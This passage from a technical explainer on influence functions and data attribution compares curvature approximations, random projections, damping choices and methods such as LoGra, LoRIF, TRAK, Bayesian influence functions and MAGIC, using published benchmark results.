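| 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 4.4 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 3.5 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 1.5 |

The reduction is much greater when many curvatures are small. For 50,000 curvatures equal to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, the effective dimension is about 3,900 with λ = 0.001 and about 620 with λ = 0.01.

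Hu and colleagues prove that if k is of order (d + log(1/δ))/ε², then with probability at least 1 − δ the error in the damped score of any training gradient g and query gradient q is at most

ε · √(gᵀC⁻¹g · qᵀC⁻¹q)

as long as both gradients lie in directions where the matrix C has curvature. They also show that, for projections with normally distributed entries, no smaller order of k works for every matrix.

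The bound is weaker than it may look, because the quantities under the square root are undamped. Example B's values are 10 and 10.1, so with ε = 0.1 the bound allows an error of 1.0. This is larger than B's damped score, which is 0.91 with λ = 1.

### Queries outside the matrix's range

When C is computed from the training gradients, every training gradient lies in the range of C, the set of directions where it has curvature. A new query's gradient may lie partly outside that range. That part doesn't affect the unprojected score, because no training gradient overlaps with it, but projection mixes it with the part inside the range. Hu and colleagues call the resulting error leakage.

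Suppose the second curvature in the two-parameter model is 0 instead of 0.1, and the query's gradient is (0, 1). Training example A, with gradient (3, 0), has no effect on this query, so its score should be zero. After projection onto (1, 1)/√2, the dot product is 1.5 and the curvature is 5, which gives a score of 0.3.

Leakage shrinks in proportion to 1/√k, but the theorem that bounds it requires k to be at least on the order of the rank, even with damping. For new queries, it therefore doesn't guarantee that a k on the order of the effective dimension is enough when that dimension is much smaller than the rank.

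In practice, leakage seems to matter less than this suggests. Hu and colleagues tested a logistic regression and a small network on handwritten digits, and ResNet-9 on CIFAR-2. Each experiment used 5,000 training and 500 test examples, and C was the empirical Fisher, so its rank was at most 5,000. They measured the error relative to the square root in the bound and took the 95th percentile. That percentile began to fall once k was about as large as the effective dimension, and leakage decreased quickly as k grew.

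Getting close to the best LDS took more dimensions, between 10 and 100 times d. With a rank of 5,000, using 100 times d dimensions saves nothing unless d is below 50.

### Projecting each layer from both sides

A projection matrix can itself be too large to store. An ordinary random matrix that shortens the gradient of the 768-by-3,072 layer to 36,864 numbers would have 87 billion entries. *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* (2024) introduced LoGra, which avoids this by multiplying the gradient by one small random matrix on the input side and another on the output side. Reducing the 768 inputs to 96 and the 3,072 outputs to 384 also gives 36,864 numbers, but the two matrices have only 1.25 million entries in total.

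This two-sided projection also fits K-FAC, because projecting A ⊗ S in this way gives the Kronecker product of a smaller A and a smaller S. The guarantee is weaker, though. Under Hu and colleagues' bounds, halving the error takes about four times as many dimensions with an ordinary projection and 16 times as many with a two-sided one. They have no such bounds for EK-FAC, because the eigenvalue correction breaks the Kronecker structure their proofs rely on.

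LoGra, TrackStar and LoRIF all project from both sides and treat layers separately. They differ in what they store and invert:

- LoGra stores each example's projected loss gradient in full. For each layer it inverts GᵀG + λI, where the rows of G are the projected gradients, so this is a damped empirical Fisher without the factor 1/n.
- TrackStar, from Chang and colleagues, uses the same kind of matrix and estimates it in a single pass over the data. Its cost grows linearly with the size of the model and of the dataset.
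- *LoRIF* keeps only the r directions in which GᵀG is largest and treats the curvature in all others as zero. Its inverse divides by the curvature plus λ in the r directions and by λ elsewhere. With r = 0, the score is a plain dot product.

LoRIF's approximation allows longer projected gradients. Reducing both sides of the GPT-2 layer by a factor of 4 leaves 147,456 numbers in each gradient, and a full matrix with that many rows and columns would take up 87 gigabytes for that one layer. LoRIF also compresses the stored gradients by approximating each projected gradient matrix as a product of two thin matrices, so the 96 × 384 matrix above shrinks from 36,864 numbers to as few as 480.

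The following results are for GPT-2 small with about 233,000 training sequences and 487 queries.

| Method | LDS | Storage | Time for all queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 0.39 | 2.1 GiB | 20 hours |
| LoGra | 0.31 | 575 GiB | 211 seconds |
| LoRIF, least compressed | 0.34 | 511 GiB | 287 seconds |
| LoRIF, more compressed | 0.21 | 16.6 GiB | 26 seconds |

EK-FAC has the best score and needs little storage, but it recomputes every training gradient. The other methods compute the gradients once in advance, and the times in the table exclude that step. EK-FAC may well be the better choice for a handful of queries, but storing the gradients would save a lot of computation for someone who expects to run thousands of queries over several months.

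LoRIF also ran on Apertus-70B, with 3.8 million fine-tuning examples. It used 334 GiB and answered 1,000 queries in under four minutes, while LoGra used 1,815 GiB and took 18 minutes. Retraining a model this large many times wasn't feasible, so the test was whether one more training step on the top-ranked examples made the query's answer more probable. LoRIF scored 0.26% and LoGra 0.18%.

### Choosing the damping strength

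The damping that makes the projection most accurate doesn't necessarily give the most useful scores. Heavy damping (a large λ) brings projected scores closer to the unprojected damped ones, but it also removes most of the information about curvature. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, the LDS was usually highest at an intermediate λ, while the projection error was smaller at larger values.

The ASTRA experiments suggest that too much damping can lower the LDS. Discarding flat directions altogether clearly lowered it, and heavy damping suppresses the same directions.

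In their language-model experiments, Grosse and colleagues set λ in each layer to a tenth of the mean eigenvalue. In the two-parameter model, the mean of 10 and 0.1 is 5.05, so λ would be about 0.5. B's score would fall from 10 to 1.65 and A's would barely change, so B would be about 6 times as influential as A instead of 33 times. This rule is easy to apply, but it has no direct connection to how the model was trained.

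ASTRA sets its damping from the number of training steps and the learning rate. Stopping training has much the same damping effect as stopping LiSSA early, so K training steps at learning rate η correspond to a damping of roughly 1/(ηK). The researchers divided the digit classifier's 1,920 training steps into three segments of 640. The learning rate was 0.03, but momentum made the steps about ten times as effective, which gave an effective learning rate of about 0.3 and a damping of 1/(0.3 × 640) = 0.0052.

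Another option is to try several values of λ and keep the best. Hu and colleagues suggest first using a large k to choose the λ with the highest LDS on a small validation set, then computing the effective dimension at that λ and setting k to a suitable multiple of it. Choosing λ first makes sense because the two settings interact. Park and colleagues had seen LDS fall at large k with TRAK. According to Hu and colleagues, the experiments in *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* trace that fall to this interaction.

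Choosing λ by the LDS requires retraining, which attribution methods are supposed to avoid. *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* tested popular methods across many settings and found that they need tuning. It proposes a substitute for the LDS that can select λ for influence functions without retraining.

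## How much the choice of matrix changes the results

In experiments with retrained models, the choice of curvature matrix can change the LDS a great deal, but so can averaging over more models or including more layers. The best-known benchmark, from the paper that introduced TRAK, varied all of these at once.

### TRAK's 2023 benchmark

Park and colleagues compared TRAK with influence functions and several other methods, including TracIn and datamodels. TracIn adds up dot products between gradients at several points during training and uses no curvature matrix. Datamodels are the additive scores that Ilyas and colleagues fitted directly to the outputs of retrained models. Each LDS in the table follows the usual procedure, except that influence functions were so slow that they were tested on only 50 to 100 queries instead of 2,000. The brackets show how many trained models each method used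 to compute its scores. QNLI is the question-answering task from the Lindisfarne example.

| Task | TRAK | Influence functions | TracIn | Datamodels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.271 (20) | 0.037 (1) | 0.056 (20) | 0.199 (5,000) |
| QNLI | 0.416 (10) | 0.114 (1) | 0.077 (1) | 0.344 (20,000) |
| ImageNet | 0.188 (100) | 0.037 (20) | 0.008 (1) | 0.145 (30,000) |

On CIFAR-10, TRAK took 20 minutes on one graphics processor and datamodels took 2,500. Influence functions would have taken about 20,000 minutes, or two weeks, for the full set of queries, because LiSSA runs thousands of steps for each one. Retraining more models would improve the datamodel results, and with enough of them datamodels beat TRAK, but that takes much more computing time.

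### Was the comparison even?

We can't conclude from the benchmark that TRAK's matrix is better than the Hessian, because the two methods also differed in other ways. Influence functions covered only the last layer, while TRAK covered the whole network. TRAK also averaged over 20 models on CIFAR-10 and 10 on QNLI, while influence functions used one model on each. When Park and colleagues restricted TRAK to one model and the last layer, its LDS was 0.006. They don't name the dataset for that figure, but influence functions scored higher than this on both CIFAR-10 and QNLI.

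The LDS of about 0.19 mentioned earlier for influence functions on QNLI is higher than the 0.114 in the table, perhaps because it averages over more models.

The LDS also favors TRAK. Park and colleagues designed TRAK to do well on the LDS, and they trained its models on random halves of the data, the same way models are trained for the LDS. This advantage is probably modest, because the same scores also predicted the outputs of models trained on three quarters of the data.

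Influence functions have improved since then. On a subset of CIFAR-10, EK-FAC scores 0.25 and ASTRA scores 0.6, both far above 0.037. These scores can't be compared directly with TRAK's 0.271 because the training set was smaller.

Influence functions did better in a more recent comparison. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, computed CIFAR-10 scores from one trained network with about 2 million parameters. EK-FAC had a consistently higher LDS than both TRAK and plain gradient dot products. This time TRAK was at a disadvantage, because it relies on averaging over several models and had only one. Kreer and colleagues acknowledge this and include TRAK mainly for reference. Still, people who study a large language model usually have only one, so this test is more relevant to them.

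The LDS values in this comparison are hard to interpret because Kreer and colleagues trained one model per subset instead of five, which leaves more seed noise. When they repeated the whole experiment with five different seeds, the LDS varied substantially, although the scores for EK-FAC, dot products and their own method rose and fell together.

Their formula for the LDS also differs from the standard one, which measures how well a method ranks the subsets for a given query. Theirs measures how well it ranks the queries for a given subset. If their code follows the formula, a method could score well by identifying which test images are difficult, even if it couldn't tell one subset from another.

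### Replacing the Hessian one step at a time

To isolate the matrix, Hong and colleagues kept the model, the gradients and the test fixed and changed only the matrix. They went from the Hessian to K-FAC in four steps:

1. Replace the Hessian with the GGN, which drops the residual.
2. Set the entries that link different layers to zero, which gives the block GGN.
3. Replace each layer's block with its EK-FAC approximation.
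4. Replace EK-FAC's measured eigenvalues with K-FAC's less accurate ones.

The networks had to be tiny for the exact Hessian to be computable. They classified 8 × 8 images of handwritten digits, with 1,617 images for training and 179 as queries. The LDS used 100 random halves of the training set and 50 seeds for each, so every setting took 5,000 training runs. TRAK's benchmark used a tenth as many seeds per subset.

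Hong and colleagues also measured how well each matrix approximates the Hessian. They multiplied a training gradient v by the inverse of the approximate matrix Ĥ and then by the real Hessian. A perfect inverse would return v, so the error is

‖HĤ⁻¹v − v‖² / ‖v‖²

averaged over training gradients. The table shows how much each step contributed to the total increase in this error and to the total loss of LDS, for networks with eight layers of 16 units.

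| Step | Error, 10 epochs | LDS loss, 10 epochs | Error, 100 epochs | LDS loss, 100 epochs | Error, 1,000 epochs | LDS loss, 1,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian to GGN | 3.5% | 72% | 2.6% | 19% | 0.04% | 5% |
| GGN to block GGN | 6.7% | 13% | 12.6% | 26% | 8.3% | 47% |
| Block GGN to EK-FAC | 29.6% | −2% | 26.8% | 30% | 50.7% | 9% |
| EK-FAC to K-FAC | 60.2% | 18% | 58.1% | 24% | 41.0% | 39% |

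These percentages are shares of the total drop in LDS between the Hessian and K-FAC, and each column adds up to 100% apart from rounding. The paper's text describes the 72% as a fall of about 71.6 percentage points, which would mean the LDS dropped by 0.72. But as a share, it means that if the LDS fell by 0.10 in total, the switch to the GGN accounted for 0.07 of that. The total drop also shrinks with training, because the methods' LDS values get closer. After 1,000 epochs the total is small, and the switch to the GGN accounts for only 5% of it.

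This pattern fits the theory, since the residual, the difference between H and the GGN, depends on the output errors. The residual fell sharply relative to H during training and then levelled off. For a network trained this long, replacing H with the GGN, which equals the Fisher here, barely worsened the results, while ignoring the links between layers worsened them much more.

The Hessian's better LDS after 10 epochs is harder to explain. The Hessian of a barely trained network probably has negative curvatures, which flip the sign of some contributions to the score, and this would favor the GGN. The PBRF also leads to the GGN when training is unfinished, but the LDS measures the effect of retraining. The 72% comes from a deep network early in training, and Hong and colleagues warn that their uncertainty intervals remain sizeable under both conditions.

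A step's share of the error poorly predicts its share of the LDS loss. After 10 epochs, moving from the block GGN to EK-FAC added 30% of the error but slightly raised the LDS. According to the abstract, K-FAC's eigenvalues cause most of the error and most of the loss in attribution quality. In the paper's tables, however, the step from EK-FAC to K-FAC never accounts for more than 46% of the LDS loss. The evidence is stronger for the broader finding that more accurate matrices tend to give better scores.

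The share of the LDS loss that came from the first step, switching to the GGN, did not rise or fall steadily with depth. After 100 epochs, it was 12% in networks with one hidden layer, 40% with four and 19% with eight. All the methods did worse in deeper networks, where the links between layers made up more of the curvature. Width mattered less, and the GGN's share stayed between 12% and 19% in networks with one hidden layer of 32, 64 or 128 units.

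The way Hong and colleagues inverted the matrices also limits what we can conclude. Their pseudo-inverse inverts curvatures with an absolute value above 0.0001 and sets the rest to zero. A curvature of 0.00011 therefore multiplies the gradient's component in that direction by about 9,100, while a curvature of 0.00009 removes it. A very small error in a curvature near the threshold can greatly change a score, and they didn't test other thresholds.

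The experiments used no damping, because it would have affected the matrices differently and made the comparison unfair. Most practical methods use damping, which makes errors in the matrix matter less. If the true curvature in some direction is 0.1 but the approximation is 0.2, the error halves that direction's contribution to the score without damping. With a damping of 1, the contribution falls by only 8%, from 1/1.1 to 1/1.2. The differences between matrices may therefore be smaller in practice, although convolutional networks and transformers could have problems that these small networks don't.

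### A test on language models

Retraining most language models thousands of times is impractical. Sindlinger and colleagues needed far fewer runs because they tested whether attribution methods can find training sentences of a known kind. They trained GPT-2-type models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, then trained others without the sentences that contain a particular grammatical construction or fact. They kept only the queries that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong, so the removed sentences plausibly explain the full model's success.

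Each query is a correct sentence paired with an incorrect one, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". A training sentence's score is its influence on the correct sentence minus its influence on the incorrect one. The test is how many of the ten highest-scoring training sentences, out of about 5 million, contain the construction or fact that the query is about.

Sindlinger and colleagues compared the identity matrix, which leaves a plain dot product, with TrackStar's projected empirical Fisher and a projected version of K-FAC. TrackStar's matrix also includes the queries' gradients, to reduce the weight of components that the queries share. For all three, they scaled the gradients to length 1 after applying the matrix, so a training sentence couldn't rank highly just because its gradient was large.

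The table gives the highest share that any of the three achieved with the largest models. BM25 is a standard search method that ranks texts by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight.

| Construction or fact | Correct example | Best result | Best matrix | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "There" with a quantifier | There are few cars | 86% | K-FAC | Lower |
| Word order in questions | Which girls ran? | At most 51% | K-FAC | About the same |
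| Words that need a negative | I'm not playing anymore | At most 51% | K-FAC | Lower |
| Reflexive pronouns | The boy hurt himself | 30% | K-FAC | 100% |
| Facts, mixed corpus | Paris is in France | 35% | TrackStar | Lower |
| Facts, Wikipedia | Paris is in France | 26% | TrackStar | Lower |

The plain dot product was consistently the weakest of the three methods, so using a curvature matrix helped. K-FAC came close to TrackStar on facts, which makes it the most consistent choice. But the kind of query affected the results more than the choice between K-FAC and TrackStar did.

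BM25 gets a perfect result on reflexive pronouns because the two sentences in each pair differ only in the pronoun, so subtracting one score from the other leaves a search for that single word. On facts, the same subtraction makes BM25 less accurate. If "Paris is in France" is paired with "Paris is in Germany", only the countries differ, so any sentence about France scores well whether or not it mentions Paris.

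Sindlinger and colleagues also tested EK-FAC on a sample of 500,000 sentences, with damping set to 0.1. Averaged over the four constructions, 56.1% of its top ten sentences were of the right kind, compared with 55.9% for K-FAC. The two methods' rankings had a correlation of at least 0.97. In the digit networks, by contrast, the step from EK-FAC to K-FAC accounted for a large part of the loss in LDS. Damping may explain some of the difference, and finding sentences of the right kind is a different task from predicting the outputs of retrained models.

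The method used to compress the gradients affected the results more than the choice of matrix did. With the same EK-FAC or K-FAC matrix, random projection produced rankings that had correlations of only 0.20 to 0.75 with those from the low-rank compression of query gradients used in the 52-billion-parameter study. The exact figures are uncertain because this comparison used just 16 query pairs per construction.

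A sentence that counts as a miss in this test may still have influenced the model. For example, a training sentence like "the boy hurt his knee" could have helped with the query about the boy who hurt himself. For facts in the Wikipedia model, only 19% of K-FAC's top ten sentences mentioned both parts of the fact, and 66% mentioned just one. Short fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." made up 22% of the top ten, and most of them are included in these figures because they name a relevant place or person. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute the fragments to scaling the gradients, which gives a single name more weight in a very short text. They didn't retrain without the retrieved sentences, so we don't know how many of the misses influenced the model.

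Filtering didn't always remove what the model had learned. Accuracy fell from 75% to 50%, or chance, on reflexive pronouns, but only from 98% to 91% on "there", perhaps because the filter missed some sentences. Only 52 facts in the mixed corpus and 261 in Wikipedia met the condition that the full model had learned them and the filtered one hadn't. Each model had only one training seed.

### Sampling parameters instead of inverting a matrix

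All these methods need the inverse of some curvature matrix, or a substitute such as the identity. The Bayesian influence function that Kreer and colleagues propose has no such matrix. It considers many possible parameters θ around the trained ones, and parameters with a low training loss are more likely. Let the probability density of θ be proportional to

exp(−Σⱼ wⱼL(j, θ))

where wⱼ is the weight of training example j, normally 1. The score is the rate at which the average output changes as example i gains weight:

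1. Increasing wᵢ changes the logarithm of the expression above at the rate −L(i, θ).
2. The probabilities must still add up to 1, so the logarithm of the density itself changes at the rate E[L(i)] − L(i, θ), where E is the average over the distribution.
3. The average output therefore changes at the rate E[f · (E[L(i)] − L(i))], which is −Cov(L(i), f).

The score is minus the covariance between the loss on the training example and the output for the query. The example gets a positive score if the output tends to be high wherever the loss on the example is low.

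We can check this on the mean of 1, 2, 3 and 6, where the loss is ½(θ − x)² and the output is θ. The density is then a normal distribution with mean 3 and variance 1/4. If δ = θ − 3, the loss on the example 6 is ½(δ − 3)², and only the −3δ term in its expansion is correlated with θ. The covariance is −3 × 1/4 = −0.75, so the score is 0.75, the same as the influence function's.

The agreement arises because the parameters have covariance (nH)⁻¹ when the loss is nearly quadratic, so the samples reflect the inverse Hessian without it having to be computed. For a loss that isn't quadratic, the samples also reflect higher derivatives, which an influence function leaves out.

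Kreer and colleagues draw the samples by continuing training with random noise added to every step, and they record the losses along the way. A penalty of (γ/2)‖θ − θ̂‖² keeps the parameters near the trained ones, which has the same effect as damping. They also scale down the total loss, as if the training set had n′ examples instead of n. For a nearly quadratic loss, the equivalent damping is γ/n′. On CIFAR-10 they used γ = 10,000 and n′ = 200, which gives an equivalent damping of 50, compared with 10⁻⁸ for EK-FAC in the same experiment.

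Despite this difference, the two methods had similar LDS values. The Bayesian version did slightly better when there were few training images to score, and EK-FAC did slightly better when there were many. EK-FAC was also about five times faster.

The results were different for Pythia-14M, a very small language model that Kreer and colleagues fine-tuned on 4,096 text sequences.

| Method | LDS | Standard deviation |
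|---|---|---|
| Plain dot product | 0.198 | 0.109 |
| EK-FAC | 0.221 | 0.125 |
| Bayesian influence function | 0.110 | 0.112 |

The Bayesian figure is the best from a wide search over settings. Kreer and colleagues blame this result on the difficulty of sampling from a language model's parameters. The Bayesian method's main advantage is speed when there are few queries. On the largest Pythia models tested, with 18 queries and 400 training sequences, it was about 100 times faster than EK-FAC. However, much of EK-FAC's time went into fitting its matrix to a million texts, which it needs to do only once. Kreer and colleagues did not run a retraining test on models of this size.

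Here, using EK-FAC's matrix instead of a plain dot product raised the LDS by only 0.023, far less than the inverse matrix raised TRAK's LDS on CIFAR-2. The length of training may explain much of the difference. Training on half of the 4,096 sequences in batches of 256 takes only eight steps. The opposing gradients from the rest of the data then have little time to build up, so an example affects the model mainly through its own gradient.

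### Differentiating through the training run

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) accounts exactly for the number of training steps. It computes the derivative of the final output with respect to each example's weight through every step of the run, so it doesn't need to assume that training has reached a minimum or invert a matrix. An algorithm called REPLAY works backwards from the trained model and adds up each example's contributions. It stores only a few intermediate model states and recomputes the others as needed.

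Estimating the mean of 1, 2, 3 and 6 by gradient descent shows how differentiating through training differs from the influence function. At θ = 0 the average gradient is −3, so one step of size 0.5 moves θ to 1.5. The example 6 contributes 0.5 × 6/4 = 0.75 of this movement, and without it θ would be 0.75. Differentiating through the step gives the example's contribution exactly. The influence function assumes that training has converged at 1.5 and gives (6 − 1.5)/4 = 1.125.

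The derivative is exact, but using it to predict the effect of removing an example is an extrapolation. After three steps, θ is 2.625 and the true effect of the 6 is 1.11. Differentiating through training gives an estimate of 0.94, and the influence function gives 0.84.

*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) describes MAGIC's predictions as near-perfect estimates of the effect of removing training data. That makes MAGIC a useful standard for methods that need less compute, but it predicts something different from the usual LDS target. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) explains that conventional attribution predicts the average result of training from a fresh random start, while MAGIC fixes all randomness, so the output depends only on the weights of the examples. This removes the seed noise that limits even a perfect method on the usual LDS. MAGIC suits questions about one particular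 model, but its success doesn't show that an influence function could predict the average of many models equally well.

MAGIC also needs a lot of computation. For a run of T steps, REPLAY takes about T + T log T training steps and stores about log T states. If the logarithm is base 2, a run of 1,024 steps would need about 11,000 training steps, or 11 times the original training. This scores all training examples for one query, and each further query needs another backward pass. Sindlinger and colleagues left MAGIC out of their comparison for this reason.
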